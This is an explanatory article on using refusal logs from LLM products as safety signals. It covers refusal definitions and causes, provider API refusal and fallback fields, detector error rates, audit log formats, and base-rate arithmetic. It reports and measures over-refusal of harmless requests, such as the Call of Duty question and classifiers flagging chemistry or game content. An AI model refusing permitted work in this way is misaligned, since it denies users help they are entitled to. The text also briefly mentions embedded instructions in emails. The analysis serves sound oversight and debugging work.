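# Refusal logs as safety signals: what declined requests reveal about instructions, policies and users

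## Refusals, instructions and the case for keeping a record

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. Products built on large language models routinely refuse requests, from those for help with a violent crime to questions about a file the user forgot to attach. The company running the product can keep a record of each refusal, with data such as the request, the instructions in force at the time and the reply. A collection of these refusal records is a refusal log.

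Refusal logs are useful for debugging. A more ambitious claim is that they also serve as a safety signal, because reading many refusals together will reveal badly worded instructions, filters that block harmless text, people attempting misuse, and policy gaps. A policy gap is a kind of request that the written rules don't cover, or for which they are contradictory or ambiguous. Testing the claim about safety requires some background on where a model's instructions come from.

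### Who instructs a deployed model

A deployed model takes instructions from several parties. The developer trains the model and sets the outer rules. An operator is a business or programmer that builds a product on that model, such as an airline's customer-service chat. The operator steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The user types the requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, calls these three parties Claude's "principals" and gives them trust in roughly that order. Each party's role in the conversation determines which principal it is, so a programmer who writes an app and then chats with it is both operator and user.

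OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT, ranks instructions more finely, in a "chain of command". Root rules rank highest, and nobody in a conversation can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can supply, rank second, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and, last, guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly waives the guideline against swearing. OpenAI's term "developer" is confusing because it means the customer who builds on its models. Anthropic's term for that customer, "operator", is less ambiguous.

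A model that uses tools to search the web or open emails reads text written by strangers, and some of that text contains instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an instruction inside a shared email as information about the email rather than a command to follow. OpenAI gives tool output and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to gather every candidate instruction, discard any that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-ranking one, discard any that a later message at the same rank supersedes, and follow the rest. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. From here on, "policy" means the written rules on what a model may do, from the developer's usage policy and model specification down to the operator's system prompt.

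In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline's system prompt tells the model not to discuss current weather conditions, even if a customer asks. Anthropic wants Claude to reason as a new employee would and guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be forecasting delays, although out of context the instruction looks like withholding useful information. Claude would then tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject. The customer, who asked a harmless question, may have no way to see the instruction behind the refusal, and the operator who wrote the instruction often isn't watching the conversation. OpenAI may also insert system messages that the operator doesn't know about. Because often no one sees both the refusal and the instructions behind it, probably the plainest reason for keeping a record is that it can put them side by side.

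### What counts as a refusal

The definition at the top follows von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024). *Cannot or Should Not?* defines a refusal as any output in which the model partially or completely declines to comply with an instruction. The paper writes this as a function *r*(*S*, *I*, *O*) that returns 1 or 0, where *S* is the system prompt, *I* the messages so far and *O* the output. The label therefore applies to the whole exchange, including the system prompt, rather than just the reply.

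The words "all or part" matter more than they used to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It rewards the model for helping as far as safety permits, instead of making it choose between full compliance and refusal. A model trained this way will often redirect the user or give a partial answer without the actionable details, where an older model would have declined.

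Researchers disagree on how to classify such answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human labellers to mark a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat partial compliance as a separate class. They judge replies by what the model delivered rather than what it announced, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer anyway. The same reply could count as a refusal in one log and not in another, so a refusal rate means little without the definition used to calculate it.

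A false refusal, which many researchers call over-refusal, is a refusal of a request that the applicable policy, properly read, allows. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which a model may refuse because of the word "kill". That paper defines over-refusal as the refusal of a harmless request, but policy is a better standard for reading logs. In the airline example, refusing a harmless question about the rain is correct because the operator ruled the subject out.

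This yardstick works only if a proper reading exists, and in a policy gap there may be none. Von Recum and colleagues examine whether a refusal occurred, not whether it should have, because they hold that the second question requires ethical judgements that vary with culture and law. Anyone who wants to act on a log still has to answer that question. A company can't avoid it by refusing whenever in doubt, at least on Anthropic's view that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

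### Four causes

Some refused requests are harmful. Li and colleagues asked models for a detailed tutorial on paralysing someone with a knife, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined. This refusal is the intended behaviour, so anything a log adds would be about the person asking.

Unclear or conflicting instructions can also lead to refusals. Suppose the airline's system prompt forbids discussing the weather but also tells the model to explain the reason for any delay. If a customer asks why a flight is late and the reason is a thunderstorm, a full answer would break the first instruction and silence would break the second. The rule that later messages take precedence doesn't help, because both instructions are in the same message. The model might well refuse, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the prompt.

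A model may also refuse because it can't do what was asked, as when a user asks it to fix an error in a program but forgets to paste the program. Von Recum and colleagues call these "cannot" refusals, as opposed to "should not" refusals. The category also covers requests that require skills or tools the model lacks, or knowledge of events after its training data ends. OpenAI's rule is that the model should be open about what it can't do, carry out the remaining instructions, and refuse only if there is no way to proceed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, added to the specification in August 2026.

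The last cause is an over-sensitive filter. Many providers run classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs or outputs for dangerous content. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) checked Anthropic's classifiers against real conversations and found that they often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful. A flag does not necessarily block the reply. When it does, the player gets a classifier refusal rather than a model-written refusal, which the model composes as ordinary text. A model without a filter can make the same kind of mistake, as the Call of Duty question shows.

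These causes overlap. Von Recum and colleagues tried to build a list of mutually exclusive refusal categories but gave up, because a mixed case is almost always possible. For example, if a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model both can't and shouldn't produce it. They settled on 16 categories that can apply together. One covers refusals caused by a system prompt, the cause that matters most to an operator, but they had to drop it from their labelled data because most public training datasets contain no system prompts.

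The four causes also leave out cases where the policy plainly rules out a request but many of the people making it have a legitimate purpose. *Your Refusal Logs Are a Product Backlog in Disguise*, a post on a practitioner's blog, calls this "policy mismatch" and lists it in place of unclear instructions in a similar four-way split. Its standard example is medical questions. The model has behaved correctly and the complaint is with the policy, so clearer wording would not help.

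### Where the idea comes from

Anthropic gave the idea its best-known public statement in December 2024, when it published Clio, a system that uses Claude to summarise conversations, group them by topic and show analysts the groups instead of the conversations. In their paper on Clio, Tamkin and colleagues mention that an analyst might colour the groups by the fraction of refusals. In a video interview that accompanied the paper, the researchers said the team can look at groups with high refusal rates, recognise some as plain over-refusals, and use those topics to commission new training data (transcribed in *Clio*, a weblog post by Willison, 2024).

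Operators have since received similar advice about their own products. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation for the Claude API (the interface through which software sends requests to the model), recommends tracking the patterns and frequency of refusals to find problems in one's prompts. The developer in the interview looks across many users for faults in the model, while an operator following the documentation looks at one product for faults in the instructions. Neither source reports a measured result. The interview describes something the team can do, and the documentation gives the advice in a single line.

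OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason to expect such faults. It lists ambiguities, where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour, among the usual causes of a revision to the specification. It also argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act with more autonomy. An ambiguity could show up in refusals, though a model that misreads a rule may just as easily comply when it shouldn't.

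### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for treating refusal logs as a safety signal runs like this:

1. The record catches most refusals.
2. The cause of a refusal can be inferred from its record and context.
3. Faults in instructions, and dangerous use, show up as patterns.
4. Companies can keep and read the records at an acceptable cost to users.
5. Acting on the records makes later behaviour better, and not merely more permissive.

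The first premise would be false if most refusals reached the user as ordinary prose that no system marks as a refusal. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 2% of cases an error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request, while in 77% the model returned a message that did not comply. A log that kept only the filter's blocks would have missed nearly all of those refusals. These proportions could be quite different in live traffic, since the test used only harmful prompts.

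The second premise is at risk because different causes can leave identical records. In the same study, 70% of non-compliant messages gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's rules, 1% cited a lack of ability and 23% gave no reason. For GPT-4o, the share with no reason was 92%. GPT-5.5 labelled the reasons as a judge model (a language model that sorts responses into categories) and matched the human label in 72 of 77 test cases. Even a stated reason is only text the model generated, so it may not match the real cause. The premise fails if such mismatches are common and the surrounding context can't correct them.

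The third premise can hold even if the second sometimes fails. An operator can learn very little from one unexplained refusal, but four hundred that began on the day somebody edited the system prompt would suggest that the edit caused them. The third premise would fail if faults were too thinly spread to form a group, or if dangerous users left no cluster of refusals. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding a single instance of extreme misuse, and that it may miss harm that someone has split across several requests to different models.

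The cost in the fourth premise is mostly a loss of privacy. *Your Refusal Logs Are a Product Backlog in Disguise* points out that people who suspect a system will turn them down may not expect anyone to keep the question. The premise would be false if useful analysis needed the full text of requests that users had not agreed to share or that the law forbids a company to keep. It would also be false if knowing they were on record stopped people from asking sensitive questions they had every right to ask. Some customers also have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. If the analysis had to include their requests, the provider would have to break that promise.

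Evidence for the fifth premise is the easiest to fake, because a developer can shorten any refusal log by training the model to refuse less, and the shorter log will look like progress. The premise would be false if the changes that removed false refusals also made the model comply with more harmful requests, so a fair test has to count both false refusals and harmful requests the model answered. A refusal log can't supply the second count because it doesn't include requests the model answered.

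## What a refusal record captures and what it misses

The first premise is that the record captures most refusals. That depends on where in the system requests stop, because each stopping point leaves a different trace.

### Where a request can stop

Suppose a customer of a software-support product that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models asks for a script that scans a company network for open ports. Both administrators and attackers routinely run such scans. This example uses Claude because the documentation for its API describes refusals in some detail.

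Anthropic's API first checks that a request is valid and returns a 400 error if it isn't. Standard monitoring software counts errors, so these failures are hard to miss. Most of them probably have nothing to do with safety, and a refusal log that included them all would fill up with programming mistakes. But Anthropic's copyright check also returns 400 errors, so leaving them all out would lose some real refusals.

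Classifiers then check each valid request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if one of them declines the request, the operator's software receives a normal response with HTTP status 200, the code for success. The `stop_reason` field, which records why the output ended, has the value "refusal". The `stop_details` field contains a category and a short explanation. For the port scanner, the category would probably be "cyber". The other named categories are "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with building competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (requests to print the model's internal reasoning) and "general_harms", which covers the rest of the usage policy.

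The category in `stop_details` is null when a refusal fits no named category. Anthropic describes this null as a permanent value rather than a placeholder, so a dashboard that counts only named categories will undercount refusals. `stop_details` also contains an explanation, but its wording isn't stable, so software that searches it for a particular phrase will break when Anthropic rewords that phrase.

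The category also doesn't establish that the user meant harm, since Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger "cyber". The billing rules are a rough guide to how reliable each category is. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", where it measures few false positives (as of September 2026). It doesn't charge for such refusals in "cyber" or "general_harms", so an operator could reasonably treat a "cyber" record as weaker evidence of misuse than a "bio" record.

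If the classifiers let the port-scanning request through, the model may still decline in its own words. That refusal arrives as ordinary text, and no field distinguishes it from an answer. A classifier can also interrupt the model partway through the script. The stop reason is "refusal" again, but some text has already arrived, which Anthropic tells developers to discard. The count of output tokens (the fragments of words in which a model writes) is zero if the refusal came before any output, which distinguishes it from an interruption.

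Monitoring that counts only errors will miss all refusals, whether they come from a classifier or are written by the model. Batches, in which an operator submits many requests for later processing, are even more misleading because the API gives a refused item the result type "succeeded". An operator who submitted ten thousand requests overnight could receive a report of ten thousand successes even if several hundred were refused and came back empty.

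A refusal record that keeps only the user's latest message could leave out the text that set off a classifier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers review everything the model reads, including its memory.

The balance between classifier blocks and model-written refusals varies widely from model to model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had 794 classifier blocks and 790 model-written refusals, so a log of only stop reasons or only refusing text would have missed about half of its refusals. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their creators had labelled harmless.

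The other models mostly refused in prose. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks and 1,029 written refusals, and two Gemini models together had 57 and 2,272. The input classifiers for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini blocked nothing, while the models wrote 1,990 and 1,599 refusals respectively. Output filters accounted for only four events across the whole screening. Researchers had assembled most of these prompts to provoke refusals, so the earlier caution about live traffic applies here too. Still, a log of blocks that works tolerably for Opus 5 would be almost blank for Haiku 4.5, a model from the same company.

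### Refusals that end in an answer

An operator can have the API retry a refused request on another model, which Anthropic calls fallback. A customer who asks for a port scanner may then get an answer, perhaps from Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5. The operator's software receives a single response with the normal stop reason, "end_turn", and `stop_details` is null. A log that records only responses with the stop reason "refusal" will miss this request, even though a classifier declined it.

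An analyst can recover the refusal from other fields. The `model` field gives the model that answered rather than the one the operator requested. A `fallback` block in the content marks the switch between models, and its `trigger` field gives the category of the original refusal. The list `usage.iterations`, which Anthropic keeps for billing, has one entry per attempt: a "message" entry for the model that declined and a "fallback_message" entry for the model that answered.

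Later turns are harder to find because they contain no fallback block. After a fallback, the API stores for about an hour which model answered and sends further requests in that conversation straight to it, so no model declines them. Anthropic calls this sticky routing, and its purpose is to avoid paying for an attempt that a classifier would predictably decline again. A "fallback_message" entry without a "message" entry for the requested model identifies these turns.

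It isn't obvious how to count such turns. They aren't refusals by the definition used here, and the customer may have moved on to a question about printers that the original model would have answered. But a log that records only the port scanner turn will understate how much of the conversation the block affected. Counting such turns separately from refusals avoids both problems.

Fallback can also distort the count in the other direction. If the second model has reached its request limit, the API skips the retry and returns the original refusal. Visible refusals would then rise in busy hours even if customers were asking for the same things. An operator can identify these cases because `stop_details` names a model to retry directly.

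Without streaming, the whole reply arrives at once. If a classifier interrupts the first model, the reply omits the unfinished text and looks like a refusal before any output. Only the token count in `usage.iterations` shows that the model was interrupted partway. Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may delegate some of them, can produce several refusals in one turn, and the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made inside a tool. It therefore makes sense to record each model call separately.

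Anthropic advises operators to log each refusal and each answer served by a fallback model, and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts. A widening gap would suggest that users are seeing refusals when the retry should have given them an answer.

People who measure what models can do have the same problem. *Fallbacks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), documents how the institute's testing software, Inspect, handles refusals. By default, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a real failure, so a model could look incompetent at security work when a filter had stopped it from trying. An Inspect option turns each refusal into an error instead. According to Inspect's documentation, the API doesn't report a refusal's category once a fallback model has answered, but Anthropic's documentation now shows the category in the `trigger` field. Anthropic's account is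 more likely to be current, but an operator who needs the category should check that it reaches the log.

### Other providers

In OpenAI's Responses API, a message can contain a model-written refusal in a part of type "refusal" instead of ordinary output text, and a response that a filter cut short can carry the reason "content_filter". It would be risky to assume that every reply that declines a request uses the "refusal" part. Jordan identified blocks from such machine-readable signals but used judge models to assess the text of the replies, including OpenAI's.

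OpenAI's safety errors are harder to interpret because some of them concern the account rather than the request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes one such error, `cyber_policy`, whose meaning depends on the customer. For customers with zero data retention, it can mean that a classifier found the request suspicious, and it may arrive in the middle of a streamed reply. For other customers, it means that suspicious traffic has passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily suspended access. During a suspension, harmless requests, such as one for a haiku, would also return `cyber_policy`. Anyone who read each logged error as a judgement on the accompanying request would therefore mislabel many harmless requests as cyberattacks.

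According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay a reply to a suspected user while it runs additional checks, and if a check fails, the request stops without producing any tokens. If OpenAI is confident that a user has broken its policy, it blocks that user's identifier, and all later requests return an "identifier blocked" error. A notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean that the company has found a violation, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

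OpenAI has also used something close to fallback. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company routed high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. The API's request logs recorded which model responded, so comparing that with the model requested would have revealed the switch, as it does at Anthropic.

Jordan's counts show that Google's Gemini models have both input and output filters. Jordan counted 38 input blocks on one model and 19 on the other, plus three events on Gemini 3.1 Pro in which a filter stopped the finished output. The responses contained enough information to tell input blocks from output blocks.

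Cloud platforms that resell a model can change what an operator receives. Claude also returns a refusal stop reason on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, but Anthropic offers automatic fallback inside the API only on its own service and on the version it manages on Google Cloud. On Bedrock, the operator's software has to send the retry. If the operator writes that code by hand, one customer request produces a refusal and a separate answer, and unless an identifier links them, the log will look as if the customer got no answer.

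### Finding refusals in ordinary text

If a log has no field that marks refusals written by the model, someone has to find them in the text. Phrase matching, which searches each reply for stock wording such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", takes the least computing. The alternative is to have another model read the reply, either a small classifier trained on labelled refusals or a general-purpose judge model with instructions on what counts as a refusal.

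Phrase matching overcounts refusals for some models and undercounts them for others. In Jordan's screening, it put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to two judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusing phrase and then answers. It put Opus 5's rate at 7.0%, compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to decline conversationally. Phrase matching therefore shows GPT-5 mini refusing almost five times as often as Opus 5, while the judges' ratings put the ratio below two. If an operator switched from GPT-5 mini to Opus 5, logged refusals would fall sharply, mostly because of detector error.

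Human labels allow a more direct test. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases caught only 56.4% of the refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 96.2% of the other replies (its specificity). A judge model trained to spot refusals had a sensitivity of 92.6% and a specificity of 87.7%. GPT-4o did best, with 94.0% of all labels correct, but the researchers found it too expensive for the roughly 20,000 replies they had to label. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports a sensitivity of 36% for phrase matching, with no false alarms, but that test used just 50 replies, all to harmful instructions.

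*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reported better results on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels on 90.0% of replies, and a classifier called WildGuard agreed on 96.3%.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching as a way to measure false refusals, arguing that earlier work validated it against human labels on XSTest and that its results are easier to reproduce than a commercial judge's. It also compares phrase matching with LlamaGuard-3, a filter built to judge whether content is harmful. On fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma models, LlamaGuard-3 usually reported fewer false refusals. Because phrase matching is the baseline, the comparison can't show which method was right, but the paper makes a fair point that a model trained to detect harm isn't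 necessarily good at detecting refusals. On a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, LlamaGuard-3 reported more false refusals than phrase matching (3.2% versus 0.4%). The paper's explanation is that base models don't reliably use the stock refusal phrases.

That explanation probably accounts for much of the disagreement between these studies. The accuracy of phrase matching depends largely on how predictable the model's wording is, and wording is becoming less predictable as companies train models to give partial help instead of a standard apology. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) similarly warns that ready-made refusal classifiers, which are trained on generic data, may miss the way a particular product declines. The airline's chat assistant, for example, might politely refuse without apologizing by saying "Our gate staff will have the latest on that".

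Judges also make mistakes. Jordan labelled 100 replies by hand, choosing mostly difficult ones. Where the two judges agreed with each other, they matched the human label in 81 of 89 cases, and in seven of the eight errors they labelled a reply a refusal when Jordan had labelled it an answer. People also disagree with each other. The two annotators for *A Blind Spot in Alignment* gave the same label to 90.5% of replies. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the disputed replies included requests for clarification, partial answers that followed an admitted limitation, and corrections of a false premise in the question. Those disputes are over what counts as a refusal, so more computing power won't resolve them.

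### Correcting the count

A detector with known error rates can still give a good estimate of the total. Some of the replies it flags are refusals that it caught, and the rest are false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 3% of replies as refusals, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The true refusal rate is then 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5%. In 100,000 replies, the detector would catch about 2,025 of roughly 2,530 refusals, miss about 505 and wrongly flag about 975 other replies.

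The corrected total is close to the observed one only because the misses and false alarms partly cancel. Almost a third of the flagged records are not refusals. The formula corrects the overall rate, but it can't be used to identify those records.

Specificity matters most when refusals are rare. If it were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the same observed rate of 3% would imply a true rate of about 1.3%. With the error rates of the phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the formula gives minus 1.5%, because false alarms alone would produce an observed rate of 3.8%. The negative result means that those error rates don't fit this traffic. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* measured them on questions about biological risks, where many replies are borderline, while most replies in a support chat are clearly answers.

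So operators need to measure the error rates on their own replies, and measure them again whenever the model changes. To measure a specificity of 0.99 to within half a percentage point, someone must label about 1,500 replies that are not refusals, and even then the estimate in the example could lie between 1.9% and 3.1%. The correction applies only to refusals written by the model, because classifier refusals come with a field and can be counted directly.

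A log can capture classifier refusals almost completely if the operator reads the right fields. For model-written refusals, it can support a decent estimate of how many there were, but the collected records will be incomplete and partly wrong. That is good enough for tracking a trend but a poor basis for acting against a particular user.

### Proving that nothing is missing

An outsider cannot tell whether an operator's refusal log is honest. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a log format that would let auditors check. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. SCITT is an IETF design for signed statements in a public log that accepts additions but no deletions. The draft's motivating case is the Grok incident of January 2026. According to Kamimura,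 xAI's system generated millions of harmful images while the company claimed that its moderation was working.

Under the proposal, the system creates an ATTEMPT entry when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. The entry contains a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a fixed-length fingerprint, and never the prompt itself. The system must then record exactly one outcome for that attempt: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a completed output or ERROR for a technical failure. It signs each entry and registers it with the log service, which returns a receipt. An auditor can then check that

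attempts = denials + generations + errors

and that each outcome points to its own attempt. An attempt without an outcome suggests a request still in progress or a gap in the logging. An outcome without an attempt suggests a fabrication or a fault. The order of events matters because a system that wrote its first entry after the safety check could record only the cases that made it look good.

The check only compares log entries with each other. If the system never creates an ATTEMPT for a request, both sides of the equation stay the same and the audit passes. Removing an attempt together with its outcome also preserves the equation, although the log service's own records might expose the deletion. The January revision of Kamimura's draft claimed that early logging "prevents" selective logging, but the October revision claims only that it makes selective logging detectable among registered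 attempts.

When a chat model writes a refusal, it declines the request but also successfully generates text. A company could therefore record the refusal as GENERATE, and the totals would still balance. To record it as DENY, the company would need a refusal detector, which is subject to the errors described above.

The proposal remains an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF. The January revision expired on 3 August 2026. Kamimura posted a replacement that month and the latest revision on 24 October 2026, which expires on 27 April 2027. He knows of no implementation outside his own organisation, and reports that no regulator, court or auditor has accepted such a record as evidence.

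*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), an individual draft, describes a test in which an operator runs a published set of attacks against its own agent system. The operator signs a record of each attack, including the events that would have appeared if the attack had succeeded. Because the list of attacks is public, a missing refusal is easy to notice. However, the operator vouches for its own test, and the result doesn't cover live traffic.

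Operators can test their refusal logging with little effort. They can regularly send a few requests that are certain to be refused, using the same path as customers' requests, and check that each one appears in the log. If one is missing, the logging is broken, which analysis of the log alone would not have revealed.

### A minimal record

A useful record can be fairly small. The fields below follow from the failures described above.

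| Field | What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Call | An identifier, the time, and the identifier of the turn or agent that made the call | Links a refusal to its retry |
| Models | The model requested and the model that answered, with versions | Exposes fallback, sticky routing and rerouting |
| Stopping point | Validation, classifier before output, model's own text, classifier during output, or account block | Separates faulty filters from cautious models |
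| Provider's signal | Status or error code, stop reason and category, with null kept as null | Allows re-sorting if the stopping point was wrong |
| Attempts | The model, outcome and number of output tokens for each attempt | Recovers refusals that ended in an answer |
| Instructions | Version numbers for the system prompt, tool descriptions and policy | Ties a change in refusals to an edit |
| Detection | The detector's name, version and label, with "partly answered" as a separate label | Makes the count correctable |
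| User | A pseudonym, such as a hash of the account number | Shows whether forty refusals came from forty people or one |
| Text | A pointer to the full context in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion date | Lets an authorised reader look for the cause |

Operators are most likely to skip the instructions field. Kamimura's draft makes the policy identifier optional, which may be fine for an audit of whether refusals happened, but debugging is hard without it. For example, "reasoning_extraction" refusals often come from an operator's own wording, such as a system prompt that tells the model to fill in a reasoning section before it answers. Anthropic notes that the wording can also be in a tool description, so recording only the system prompt's version number may not be enough.

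The text field is the hardest to keep, more because of privacy than storage. A hash would be safer, but it matches only identical prompts, so it can't group similar requests. An operator that isn't allowed to keep the text can still fill in all the other rows if it runs the detector before deleting the reply.

Interpreting refusal records requires a count of all calls, including those the model answered, for each version of the model and the system prompt, because forty refusals in a day could be a large share of calls or a negligible one. People also have to read a small random sample of the replies that the detector classified as answers to estimate how many refusals it misses.

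## What a single refusal is evidence of

The second premise is that an analyst can infer the cause of a refusal from its record and context. Before reading the record, the analyst can use simple arithmetic to find the odds that the refusal was a mistake, and in many products those odds are high.

### How often a refusal is a mistake

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Assume that the policy forbids only harmful requests and that the system is able to do everything else. The system then refuses 4,750 of the 5,000 harmful requests and 4,975 of the 995,000 harmless ones. A refusal is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right, even though the system makes the correct decision more than 99% of the time.

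Mistaken refusals are numerous because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. If the system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would make about 498 mistaken refusals, or about 9% of all refusals.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that a refused request is harmful = *h* / (1 − *h*) × *s* / *f*

Here *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The ratio *s* / *f* measures how much evidence one refusal provides. In the first example the ratio is 190, which is strong evidence, but a refusal still raises the chance that a request is harmful only from 0.5% to 49%, or about even.

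The same system can produce very different logs because *h* depends on who uses the product. The figures below are invented, for a system that receives a million requests and catches 95% of the harmful ones.

| Product | Harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Justified refusals | False refusals | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4,750 | 4,975 | 51% |
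| General assistant, better filter | 0.5% | 0.05% | 4,750 | 498 | 9% |
| Homework helper | 0.05% | 0.5% | 475 | 4,998 | 91% |
| Site that attracts attackers | 5% | 0.5% | 47,500 | 4,750 | 9% |

The homework helper and the site that attracts attackers could run the same software and store identical records, even though mistaken refusals make up nine in ten of the homework helper's total but only one in ten of the other site's.

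The false-refusal rate also varies with the questions users ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested one set of filters on two collections of chemistry questions and found that they wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so newer filters may do better. But if a research chemist's assistant had the first example's share of harmful requests and GPQA's error rate, about 98% of its refusals would be mistaken. An operator can rely on a developer's published error rate only if its users ask questions similar to those the developer tested.

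### What the wording gives away

People reading the same refusal can disagree about its cause. Von Recum and colleagues tested this in 2024, using their list of "cannot" and "should not" categories. For most of their 8,650 labelled refusals, one person checked a label suggested by GPT-4o. For 501 of them, four people chose labels independently, without seeing the suggestions. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they chose four or more different categories between them. The researchers picked unusual refusals for this test, so people would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. They attribute part of the disagreement to refusals that gave no clear reason, so the labellers had to guess from the request.

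People can agree much more easily on what reason a refusal states. In August 2026, Li and colleagues classified replies using a scheme drawn from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They recorded first whether a reply complied, then what reason it gave if it didn't, then how it was phrased, for example whether it apologised. Two coders never disagreed about the stated reason in a sample of 100 replies. The harmful prompts in the full study covered 14 categories, and about a third came from real conversations.

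In the newer study, 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave none. An ethical reason doesn't narrow down the cause much. In the older study, von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical considerations but left it out because appeals to ethics appeared alongside so many of their other categories.

The 6% that cited the model's rules aren't much more help to an operator looking for a faulty instruction. Li and colleagues' category for rules covers any appeal to guidelines, safety policies or programming, so these refusals may not identify which rule applied, or whether the developer or the operator wrote it. Every prompt in the study was also harmful, so ordinary operator instructions, such as the airline's ban on discussing the weather, had little chance to cause a refusal. A test with harmless requests and restrictive system prompts might well produce more refusals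 that cite rules.

Stated reasons also vary with the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o seldom gave any reason. With reasoning mode turned on in Qwen3-32B, an open model, refusals without a reason fell from 18% to 9% and ethical reasons rose from 75% to 83%. An operator who changed models or settings could see the reasons in the log shift even if users' requests stayed the same.

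### What happens inside the model

Research on model internals suggests that different kinds of refusal have partly different causes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared a model's average activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on requests it should decline and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a "direction" associated with refusal. The researchers calculated 11 such directions, covering forbidden content, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for forbidden content were more similar to each other than to those for impossible or incomplete requests. Removing a direction for forbidden content suppressed refusals of that kind, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the impossible or incomplete requests.

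The directions also share a component. Removing one direction calculated from all 11 sets reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Amplifying any of the directions strongly enough made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones.

The wording of the responses changed with the direction the model was pushed along. A model pushed along the direction for requests that treat it as human stressed that it wasn't human, and one pushed along the direction for incomplete requests briefly expressed confusion. The test prompts were the same each time, so the differences in wording must have come from the model's internal state rather than the request.

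That mildly supports the second premise, since it suggests that the text of a refusal carries some information about how the model classified the request. But the text can't show that the model classified the request correctly. If a model mistakes a question about attacking a king in chess for one about violence, its refusal will mention violence, just as its refusal of a real threat would. The analyst has to read the request to tell the two apart. The experiment also used three fairly small and old models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and operators who use a model through an API can't see its activations.

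### Chance, personas and phrasing

Most deployed models choose their words with some randomness, so some refusals have no identifiable cause in the record. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) examined two public collections of real conversations and found cases where a model refused a prompt in one conversation and answered an identical one in another. Vicuna-13B, for example, both refused and agreed to write a gangster's violent speech to his younger brothers. A single record therefore shows only that the model sometimes refuses the request. Finding out how often requires sending the request several more times.

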